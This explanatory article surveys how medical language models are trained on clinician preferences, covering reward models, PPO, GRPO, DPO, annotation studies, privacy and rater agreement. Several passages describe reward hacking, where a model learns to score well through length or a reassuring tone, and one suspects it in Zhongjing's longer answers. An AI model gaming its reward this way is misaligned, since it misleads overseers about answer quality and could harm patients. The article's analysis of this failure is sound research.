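# Reinforcement learning from clinician feedback for medical language models, its costs and its alternatives

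## What preference training does to a medical language model

Reinforcement learning from clinician feedback trains a language model on the judgments of doctors, nurses and other health professionals. A clinician reads two answers a model has written to the same medical question and marks the better one. Training on thousands of these choices shifts the model towards the kind of answer clinicians prefer. The method is a medical version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT and other leading developers have used since. Developers apply it, or cheaper substitutes, to models that answer patients' questions, suggest diagnoses and draft clinical notes.

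It isn't obvious that medical language models need preference training. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) reports that current models score above 90% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. But those questions include every relevant fact, and an examiner has already settled the right answer. When a patient comes in with a tight chest, the clinician has to find out the relevant facts and has no answer key.

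### What an exam score leaves out

The most serious fault is missing an emergency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short case descriptions and gave each to OpenAI's consumer health tool in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played the symptoms down. Four of the cases were clear emergencies. In 33 of the 64 responses to them, the tool told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Of these misses, 28 involved a worsening asthma attack. The tool correctly identified the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. It missed no textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

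The 52% rate is a poor guide to how often chatbots miss emergencies in general, because it comes from only two illnesses and the test made the tool answer with a single letter and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran one version of each case on six other models. On the four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format and 50% when they answered in prose, but every prose "miss" was advice to be seen the same day, which the scoring scale counted as the 24-to-48-hour option. Under-triage still occurs in better test conditions. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, let three models answer 150 respiratory questions freely and had lung specialists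 grade the results blind. The best model, ChatGPT-5.5, gave acceptable answers to 88% of the questions but recommended too little urgency on 8% of the high-risk ones, compared with 22% for Grok 4.1.

Teaching a model to send everyone to hospital would remove these misses but make it advise too much urgency, which models already do. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that 763 of 786 wrong answers advised more urgency than the case called for. The chatbots also sounded too certain. They had to rate their confidence in their advice, and 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies they missed, so a reader could not use the ratings to spot these misses. It is unclear whether training on people's preferences fixes the underlying problem. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren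 Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) cite work in which training for honesty made models use more unsure-sounding language, and argue that such language reflects which words are likely in context, not how sure the model is.

Models also fail to ask for information they need. Braitsch and colleagues built 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in which the model sees only an opening description and must request each test result over three rounds. The best of 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but 26% in the last, which included the genetic results that decide treatment. Models that requested more scored higher (a correlation of 0.69), but this doesn't show that asking raised their scores, since stronger models may simply do both. The failure was hard to detect from the models' written reasoning, as 91%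 of the graded reasoning traces passed a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. Newer models did better, so the 68% figure will become outdated. *MedClarify* (2026) reports the same weakness, with diagnostic errors rising by up to 10 to 15 percentage points when key facts are missing from a case.

Asking more questions does not always mean asking better ones, however. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models the same 200 case states and let each one diagnose, request one more fact or hand the patient to a clinician. In 137 of the states, the models did not all choose the same action. Qwen 3.8 27B requested another fact in half of the cases where it already had all the available information.

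*Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers grade machine-written medical text. The recurring complaints are statements with no support in the record (hallucinations) and omissions of things a clinician would have included. Older rubrics for doctors' own notes also cover whether a reader can follow the course of the illness. Automatic measures detect these problems poorly. The standard one, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary, so a note that drops "not" from "not allergic to penicillin" loses almost none of its score.

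Unlike exam questions, these faults have no answer key. Even triage levels are doctors' opinions. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate their cases, two clinicians looking at the same case chose the same level 63% of the time. Somebody has to judge, and the training methods below use those judgments to change a model.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, supplies most of its medical knowledge but doesn't train it to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a large pretrained model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gets the name right, then continues with fragments of unrelated web pages.

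Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the habit. Developers collect prompts with good example answers, in medicine often a doctor's actual replies to patients, and train the model to reproduce them. For one example the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the example answer, which has T tokens. The token at position t is y_t, and y_{<t} is all the answer's tokens before it. The model is π_θ, where θ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability it gives to the doctor's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far, is π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}), and log is the natural logarithm throughout. The loss falls as the model gives the doctor's words higher probability. It is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers leave the prompt's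 tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer patients rather than imitate them.

The weakness of SFT is that its loss adds up errors over all tokens without regard to their clinical importance. Suppose an example answer has 200 tokens, five of which tell the patient to go to the emergency department. A model that gets only those five wrong has a low loss, perhaps lower than a model that gives the same advice in different words. SFT also shows the model only what to write. As Lambert points out, preference training works on the whole response and shows the model which responses to avoid.

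### Preference pairs and the reward model

The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt x, an answer y_c that the judge chose and an answer y_r that the judge rejected. A few tens of thousands of pairs cannot cover every question a patient might ask, so developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer to any prompt. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number, r_φ(x, y), where φ stands for the reward model's parameters.

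To get from choices to scores, developers assume that the probability of a judge preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ, the logistic function, turns any gap z into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then makes the judges' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising, on average over all pairs,

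$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a doctor will prefer the first. If the doctor does, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the doctor prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and training adjusts the scores more strongly, raising the second and lowering the first.

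Adding ten points to both scores in this formula changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero and no score marks where an answer becomes safe. A doctor who has to choose between two dangerous answers therefore teaches the reward model only which one is less dangerous. The label also doesn't record how much worse the rejected answer was, so a pair in which that answer would have killed the patient counts as much as a pair in which it was clumsily worded.

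The content of the preference pairs matters at least as much as the formula. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) built its pairs without clinician labelling. It used doctors' real replies as the chosen answers and had a language model write the rejected ones, with instructions to play a non-expert, stay general and avoid detailed diagnosis. This produced between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs and required almost no time from doctors. The reward model trained on them learns to score specific replies above generic or hedged ones. That may be right for most questions, but when a patient's symptoms could mean several things, the hedged reply is sometimes correct, and this reward model has learned to score it lower.

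### Reinforcement learning against the score

With a reward model in hand, the language model can practise. It writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts θ so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The aim is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta K(\theta)\Big), \qquad K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

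𝔼 means an average over prompts x from the stock and answers y that the model itself writes, so the first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second term penalizes drift from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. The developer sets β, which controls the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times more likely incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points of reward.

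The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the doctors' judgment. It was trained on a limited set of answers, and a language model optimized hard enough against it will start reward hacking, which means producing answers that score well for bad reasons, such as length or a reassuring tone. The penalty keeps the answers close to those of the starting model, where the scores are still informative, but it also limits how much the doctors' preferences can change the model.

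Several algorithms pursue this aim. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the one OpenAI used in its early work, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, and reinforces whatever beats the estimate. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that network. It has the model write a group of G answers to the same prompt, with scores r_1 to r_G, and gives answer i an advantage of

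$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the scores from their mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on how far a single update can go. If four answers score 1.2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

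Scores of 0.82, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.80 would give the same advantages, even though a gap of 0.02 may be just noise in the reward model. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division for this sort of reason. Each answer is also compared only with the others in its group, so if all four miss the emergency, training still reinforces the best-written one. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a bad sentence about dosage in an otherwise good reply is reinforced along with the rest.

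The standard set-up may also help explain why models don't ask questions. Lambert describes it as a single step with one prompt, one answer and one reward, and no effect on what the user says next. If a model asks an asthmatic patient how often she has used her inhaler, the benefit comes a turn or two later, when it gives better advice, but the scoring is over by then. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) also argues that training on single turns, with rewards for direct answers, implicitly penalises pausing to ask. Clinicians who label single replies can counteract this, but only if they deliberately prefer a good question to a confident answer.

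### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the practice. It starts from a mathematical fact about the aim above, which is that the best possible model has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, take the starting model's probability for each answer and scale it up or down according to the reward r. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the Z(x) terms cancel, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. What remains involves only probabilities that the two language models can supply, and it yields a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs:

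$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_c) - s_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Developers average this loss over all the preference pairs. The quantity s_θ acts as an implied score for an answer, and it is positive if training has made that answer more likely than it was at the start. If the chosen answer has an implied score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the loss is 0.37, as before.

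Croxford and colleagues favour DPO for clinical work because it gets more out of few labels and has no separate reward model to hack. It also has less visible drawbacks. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implied scores, so training can lower the probability of the answer the doctor chose, provided it lowers that of the rejected answer further. Some of the freed probability may then go to answers that no doctor has read. Basic DPO also trains only on stored pairs, not on what the model writes as it changes. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning comes out slightly ahead in comparisons on the same data, but he holds that the choice of algorithm matters much less than the starting model and the data. The second point is probably more useful for medicine, because it shifts attention from the formulas to the people who supply the labels.

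### Who usually does the judging

The people whose feedback trained the first RLHF systems were not experts. In the best-known early experiment, by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, programs learned to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of play. By 2019 researchers were applying the idea to language models, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning that ChatGPT then followed. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a team of about 40 contractors. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), OpenAI found them through Upwork and Scale AI and picked them partly for how well they handled sensitive prompts and partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. Neither test measures medical knowledge. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues recount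 that researchers at Anthropic mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, and they cite experiments by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Those experiments weren't medical trials, but the same problem could easily arise in medicine. The asthma advice that Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded was fluent and got the warning sign right, and only its conclusion was wrong. A reader without clinical training is unlikely to notice the error, and a reward model that learns from such readers will score the answer highly.

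Clinicians can judge pairs of answers, but they have little time for labelling. Developers have therefore tried four substitutes for having a clinician judge every pair: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert-written answers, language models as judges, scoring criteria that physicians write in advance, and rewards that a computer can check.

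## How clinicians' judgments are collected and used in training

The least a developer can ask of a clinician is to choose between two answers, which produces one preference pair with no reason attached. Reading the patient's question and both answers is most of the work, so developers often ask for more feedback while the clinician has the case in mind.

### Forms of feedback

| Form | What the clinician does | What training gains |
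|---|---|---|
| Choice | Reads two answers and picks one | One preference pair |
| Ranking | Reads several answers and puts them in order | Several pairs (six from four answers) |
| Score | Marks how much better one answer is | One pair and the strength of the preference |
| Correction | Edits or rewrites an answer | An answer better than any the model wrote |
| Criteria | Lists what a good answer must include or avoid | A test for any later answer to the same question |

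A clinician who ranks four answers produces six pairwise comparisons. Judging those pairs one at a time would require reading 12 answers instead of four. The six comparisons are not independent, however, because ranking A above B and B above C implies ranking A above C.

Scores record something that a choice leaves out, which is how much worse the rejected answer was. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians compared a model trained on simulated consultations with its untrained version, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a scale from −2 to +2. Over 97 cases they preferred the trained model 87.6% of the time, by an average of 1.21 points. They gave these scores to evaluate the model, but a developer can also train on such scores by adding a margin m to the reward model's loss:

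$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

The developer sets the margin m higher for stronger preferences. If the reward model scores the two answers 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.37 without a margin and 0.80 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. Clinicians can also score several qualities separately, which can reveal differences that a single overall choice would hide. Clinicians in *ResidencyRL* preferred the trained model on every quality except freedom from hallucinations, where there was no significant difference.

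Rankings and comparative scores don't help when every answer is bad, because the best of four dangerous replies still ranks first. Corrections can solve this. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes nurses ranking a model's replies to patients and writing an ideal reply whenever they found none acceptable. The developers then discarded every pair with an unacceptable winner, and paired the nurse's reply, as the preferred answer, with each of the model's replies. *Zhongjing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a less laborious remedy. When all four of the model's answers contained errors, the developers replaced them with an admission such as "I'm sorry, I don't know". This teaches the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but not the right answer.

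Writing criteria usually takes the most thought, because the clinician has to explain why an answer is good. For the asthma patient in the triage test, one criterion might be that the answer sends him to the emergency department. It applies to any answer a model gives him, including answers from future models, whereas a preference pair covers only the two answers in it.

### Labelling the current model's answers, in rounds

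Preference pairs go out of date as the model changes. Suppose a model that writes clinic notes often invents blood results. Clinicians reject those notes, and training makes them rare. Further training on the old pairs then hardly changes the model's behaviour, since it lowers the probability of something the model now rarely writes. Meanwhile the model may have started to leave blood results out altogether, a fault no clinician has labelled. A reward model also becomes less reliable as new answers move away from the ones it was trained on, which makes reward hacking easier.

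Labels are "on-policy" if they concern answers from the model being trained, and "off-policy" if the answers come from another model or an older version. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, cite experiments in which AI feedback on a model's fresh answers worked much better than a fixed set of answer pairs. With clinicians, the practical way to keep labels close to on-policy is to work in rounds. The model writes answers, clinicians label them, the developer trains on the labels, and the updated model writes the next batch. The labels still become slightly off-policy as the model changes within each round. Shorter rounds reduce this, but the developer has to wait for the clinicians more often.

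More rounds of training don't always improve a model. In one of Wang and colleagues' early trials with AI feedback, a model's overlap with reference notes fell from 0.51 to 0.33 between the second and third rounds. Within half a pass through the training data, the model could perfectly separate the chosen notes from the rejected ones, a sign of overfitting. Smaller adjustments at each step made the later rounds more stable.

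### LLaMA-Clinic

Wang and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic Health System and the University of Illinois used this procedure to build LLaMA-Clinic, a model that turns a doctor-patient conversation into a clinic note. They started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Before training, their physicians agreed on a standard note format because the notes in the public dataset the team used varied widely in style and quality.

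The researchers first pretrained the model further on hospital discharge summaries, then applied supervised fine-tuning. They followed this with three rounds of AI feedback on about 680 dialogues, most of them synthetic. In each round, they used the model's own note as the rejected answer and a note by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as the chosen one, without having a judge compare the two. They assumed that Gemini's notes were generally better and checked this by hand in each round.

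Clinicians joined at the last stage. For each of 147 dialogues, the model wrote three versions of two sections of the note: the patient's account, and the doctor's assessment and plan. Three internists picked the best and worst version of each section and corrected the best one, for example by removing factual errors. The team then used DPO to train the model on these choices for three passes. They did this twice and stopped because of the time it took. In the second round, the three versions differed in how randomly the model chose its words, and the physicians tended to prefer the less random ones.

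The internists had instructions to ignore medical errors as long as the information came from the conversation. If the doctor in the dialogue names the wrong dose, a good note includes the wrong dose. This is reasonable for a note-taking model, but it means the model learned faithful recording from these labels rather than medicine.

Four other physicians then rated notes for 40 dialogues without knowing who had written them. They scored accuracy, completeness and readiness for use from 1 to 5, and 92.8% of the ratings for LLaMA-Clinic were 3 ("acceptable") or higher. A note with minor fabricated content could still score 3 for accuracy. The model's and physicians' assessment and plan sections both scored 4.2 for readiness. Overall, the model scored slightly higher than the physicians on completeness (4.2 against 4.1) and slightly lower on accuracy (4.2 against 4.3), but the study did not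 test whether these differences could be due to chance. The physicians' notes were written by the same three internists who had labelled the training data, so the study compared the model with the people whose preferences it was trained on.

None of these numbers isolates the effect of the clinician stage, because the four physicians saw the model's notes only after training had finished. The earlier AI feedback stage was measured separately. In the model that went on to the clinicians, it raised word overlap with Gemini's notes (ROUGE-1) from 0.35 to 0.49 for the patient's account and from 0.31 to 0.52 for the assessment and plan. The only evidence on the clinician stage itself is one worked example and the internists' impressions. Two of the three noticed a significant improvement after the first round, with fewer hallucinations. Gemini scored highest on all three criteria in the final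 test, so much of LLaMA-Clinic's quality may have come from imitating it.

The internists probably added something that Gemini could not. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.0 to predict which of three notes the physicians preferred, it was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Measuring how much the internists added would require the same four physicians to rate notes from before and after the clinician stage.

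### Zhongjing and Polaris

LLaMA-Clinic had two larger predecessors. One was Zhongjing, built at Zhengzhou University in 2023, the first Chinese medical model based on Meta's LLaMA to go through the full sequence of pretraining, SFT and RLHF. Six annotators, all medical postgraduates or practising physicians, ranked 20,000 of its outputs. Half came from prompts in the training set and half from new prompts, so that the reward model would learn to score answers to both. The annotators worked independently, and another medical expert settled disagreements. Zhongjing's developers used the rankings to train the reward model for PPO.

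Ranking answers requires annotators to combine many qualities into one judgment, so Yang and colleagues told theirs to put safety first, then professionalism, then fluency. Professionalism included asking the patient for more information when needed. Annotators judged each turn of a conversation separately, so they could reward a good question even though it didn't answer anything yet. This counteracts ordinary single-turn training's bias against asking questions.

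Yang and colleagues measured what RLHF added by comparing versions of Zhongjing with and without it. The largest gains were in safety, which human experts judged, and in answer length. Gains in professionalism and fluency, which GPT-4 judged, were relatively small. The researchers count longer answers as an improvement because such answers hold more information. However, longer answers are also a common result of reward hacking, and overly brief language was unacceptable under the ranking rules, so the reward model may have learned to favour length. The safety gain is therefore better evidence for RLHF, though Zhongjing was still behind ChatGPT on safety.

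Polaris, a 2024 system from the US company Hippocratic AI, phones patients to check on their medicines, diet and symptoms, but does not diagnose. One model talks while several specialist models check details such as doses and laboratory results. Nurses supplied training data at three points. They first held practice calls with actors playing patients. Once the developers had trained a model on those calls, it played the nurse, and real nurses reviewed its replies and rewrote the poor ones. Finally, nurses ranked the talking model's replies for RLHF, putting medical safety and accuracy above everything else.

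The figure most often cited for Polaris, more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians, is the number of clinicians who evaluated it. They posed as patients on calls and rated the system, which scored about the same as human nurses overall. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show what the nurses' rankings contributed. Hippocratic AI has since relied more heavily on checking. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), more than thirty supervisor models now monitor the conversation, and some determine when to escalate a high-risk case.

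### How ClinAlign turned choices into criteria

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent project of Ant Group and two Chinese universities, started from preferences that members of the public had already given. It gathered 103,575 questions from public datasets, each with two answers from language models. Many came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical questions, and three physicians independently relabelled each pair of answers.

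All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Lyu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 for all three and between 0.42 and 0.51 for any two. If the physicians could only choose between two answers, 70% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.40, so they may have had another option, such as calling a tie.

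Physicians agreed with the original users' labels in only 60 to 64% of cases, so a reward model trained on the users' choices would learn a preference that a given physician rejects in more than a third of medical questions. This is a good argument for asking clinicians, but disagreement among physicians weakens it. They disagreed with each other about 30% of the time, only 6 to 10 percentage points less often than they disagreed with lay users. Lyu and colleagues used the clinicians' majority vote, which gives a clear label even when one of the three disagreed, whatever the reason.

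The next step was to identify the reasons for the physicians' preferences. GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the physicians' preference, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria that an answer should meet. One physician flagged wrong or unclear criteria and added missing ones. A second physician audited the changes. If the two disagreed, the criteria went through another loop. Of the sets of criteria, 75.3% passed in the first loop, 15.4% needed a second and 9.3% needed a third. The 111 physicians who took part came from a wide range of specialties, with surgery and internal medicine the best represented. The work cost about $15,000.

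Editing a draft is quicker than writing criteria from scratch. But GPT-5.1 was told which answer had won before it drafted the criteria, so some of them may justify the choice without being the reasons for it. A busy physician may also accept a plausible criterion that she wouldn't have written. The high pass rate in the first loop could reflect good drafts, lenient reviewers or both.

Other models wrote the answers in ClinAlign's pairs, so the pairs were off-policy. Lyu and colleagues turned the pairs into criteria, which a judge model can use to apply the physicians' standards to new answers from the model in training, in every round, without more work from the physicians. If they had trained only on the pairs, the off-policy answers would have been a serious weakness.

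### OpenAI's physician network

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who work in 26 specialties and 49 languages. By June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, about 33 times the number of labels in ClinAlign (21,102). They check whether each answer is accurate, clear and suitably cautious, and point out any missing context or warning to seek care.

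The company says it turns these reviews into rubrics and other criteria that its researchers use to evaluate new models. In a separate test, one group of physicians wrote answers to representative health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and another group compared them with answers from models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the second group rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of the physicians and older models.

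OpenAI is much vaguer about training. It says that the physicians' feedback "informs how ChatGPT responds to health questions", and credits the progress both to their work and to advances in the models. It doesn't mention preference pairs, a reward model or a reinforcement learning run. Rubrics can serve as a reward in training, but OpenAI doesn't say here that it used them that way. The 700,000 reviews therefore show that a company can organise expert judgment on this scale, but they aren't evidence that RLHF on clinicians' labels produced the improvement.

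### Patient privacy

The best prompts for a medical model are real patients' questions and records, but using them creates privacy problems because the people who label the answers have to read this material and the trained model may memorise it.

Au Yeung, Shek and colleagues (2024), in *Natural language processing data services for healthcare providers*, describe an annotation service inside London hospitals of the National Health Service (NHS). They argue that hospitals should not send clinical text to outside labelling companies such as Scale AI and Upwork, through which OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors. Sending records out risks a data breach, and outsiders don't know the local abbreviations. The service's own clinicians have made more than 26,000 annotations, which link terms in the records to standard medical codes. The team also plans to have clinicians rank and rewrite a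 language model's answers, but had not yet done so. They warn that annotation is repetitive and tedious, and found that it went best when clinicians had a clinical or research question of their own to answer.

Developers can avoid using real patients. Polaris learned partly from actors with fictional medical histories, and LLaMA-Clinic's clinicians judged notes on invented dialogues. But Wang and colleagues point out that invented dialogues may contain everything a complete note needs, whereas a real doctor short of time leaves some of her reasoning unspoken.

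For memorisation, the strictest remedy is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any set S of possible resulting models,

$$P\big(M(D) \in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D') \in S\big) + \delta$$

Here δ is a small allowance for exceptions, and ε sets the strength of the protection; a smaller ε means stronger protection. Apart from that allowance, one patient's example can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and at most about 1,100 times as likely when ε is 7.

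PrivMedChat, the system that Bhujel built without clinician labelling, applies differential privacy to SFT, the reward model and PPO. All three stages need it because they use text from patients' conversations. At each training step, the procedure calculates how each example would change the model's parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, averages the changes and adds random noise. The ε values of the three stages add up. This conflicts with labelling in rounds, because each new round of training on the same patients' questions uses up more of the total. The guarantee covers individual training examples, so a patient who appears in several has less protection.

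Bhujel tested the privacy protection by trying to work out which examples the model had trained on. Random guessing scores 0.5 on the measure he used, and an attack that always succeeds scores 1. The attacks scored between 0.51 and 0.56 against the private models and between 0.52 and 0.55 against an RLHF model without the protection, so the experiment doesn't show that the protection made any practical difference. Both kinds of model had probably trained too briefly to memorise much. Only the private models have the mathematical guarantee, which also holds against attacks nobody has tried yet.

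The privacy guarantee reduced accuracy. On 500 questions about biomedical research, the ordinary RLHF model answered 63.6% correctly, while the private versions answered between 53.6% and 55.2% correctly, about the same as the model before any medical training (55.4%). The private versions mostly answered "yes". When the right answer was "no", they gave it 5 to 13% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary model. A medical model that tends to say yes could be dangerous if a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together. Hospitals that keep both the model and its users in-house may reasonably decide that they need less noise.

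### Why radiology has hardly adopted RLHF

In *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a review from the Mayo Clinic, Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025) write that the amount of feedback RLHF needs from radiologists has so far hindered its adoption. Radiology otherwise seems well suited to preference training, because radiologists write reports all day and a model's drafts are easy to compare.

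Some researchers have generated preferences automatically instead of collecting them from clinicians. Vahdati and colleagues report that Hein and colleagues had a language model score machine-written chest X-ray reports against radiologists' reports, then used the scores to form preference pairs. Banerjee and colleagues trained a model with DPO on pairs curated by GPT-4 to stop the model from inventing comparisons with earlier scans.

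Radiology can do this more easily than most specialties because its archives already hold an expert's answer for a very large number of scans. One team in the review fine-tuned a model on more than 6.5 million reports. Radiologists wrote these reports during ordinary care, so the developer needs no extra labelling time. But a model scored on its resemblance to the original report gets no credit for detecting a fracture that the radiologist missed, and may lose points for mentioning it.

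## How far clinicians agree, and what disagreement does to training

A reward model can learn a consistent standard only if the clinicians who label its training data apply one. Three physicians judged each of ClinAlign's pairs, and they were unanimous on 55.2% of them. Collecting more labels would cancel out the disagreements if they came from slips and hurried reading. But if the physicians had different ideas of good care, averaging their labels would produce a standard that none of them holds.

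### Kappa and intraclass correlation

Two doctors who labelled answers at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the doctors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two doctors label 100 answers as safe or unsafe and agree on 80. If each calls half the answers safe, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.60. If each calls 80 of the answers safe, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa falls to 0.38.

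A low kappa can therefore occur simply because most of the answers deserved the same label. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients and mostly preferred the same simulator. Kappa was −0.06 despite substantial raw agreement. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure chance-corrected agreement among more than two raters, and they use the same scale.

For scores, such as marks from 1 to 5, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

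$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The σ² terms are the variance between answers, the variance between strict and lenient raters, and the remaining variance. Suppose one doctor scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4. The variance between answers is 1, the variance between raters is 0.5 and the remaining variance is 0, so the ICC is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the second doctor were two points stricter instead of one, the ICC would be 0.33. In both cases the doctors rank the answers in the same order, so they would produce identical preference pairs. A low ICC is therefore a problem for a developer who trains on scores, but not always for one who trains on preference pairs.

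### Disagreement over HealthBench's criteria

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest study of the question. HealthBench is a set of health conversations with doctors' criteria for grading the answers. The study covers 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a given answer met a given criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion. Because 77% of the judgments were "met", they would often have agreed by chance, and correcting for this gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

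Borgohain and Mariathas then found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in the labels and the criterion explained 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained by either. Doctors who are consistently strict or lenient are therefore a minor problem. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% includes both noise in the labels and real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case. A rough calculation from the disagreement rate suggests that the real differences account for about a quarter of the 81.8%. Some of the rest may come from physicians who would judge the same case differently a second time. We can't tell how much from these data, because no physician judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas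 cite an experiment in which pathologists who reread biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Raters disagreed more often when information was missing than when the medicine was uncertain. A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Raters split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine has no clear answer. They split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as in cases with no uncertainty. This is plausible, because doctors can agree that an answer should admit that the evidence is unclear, but if the patient hasn't given her age, each doctor may imagine a different patient.

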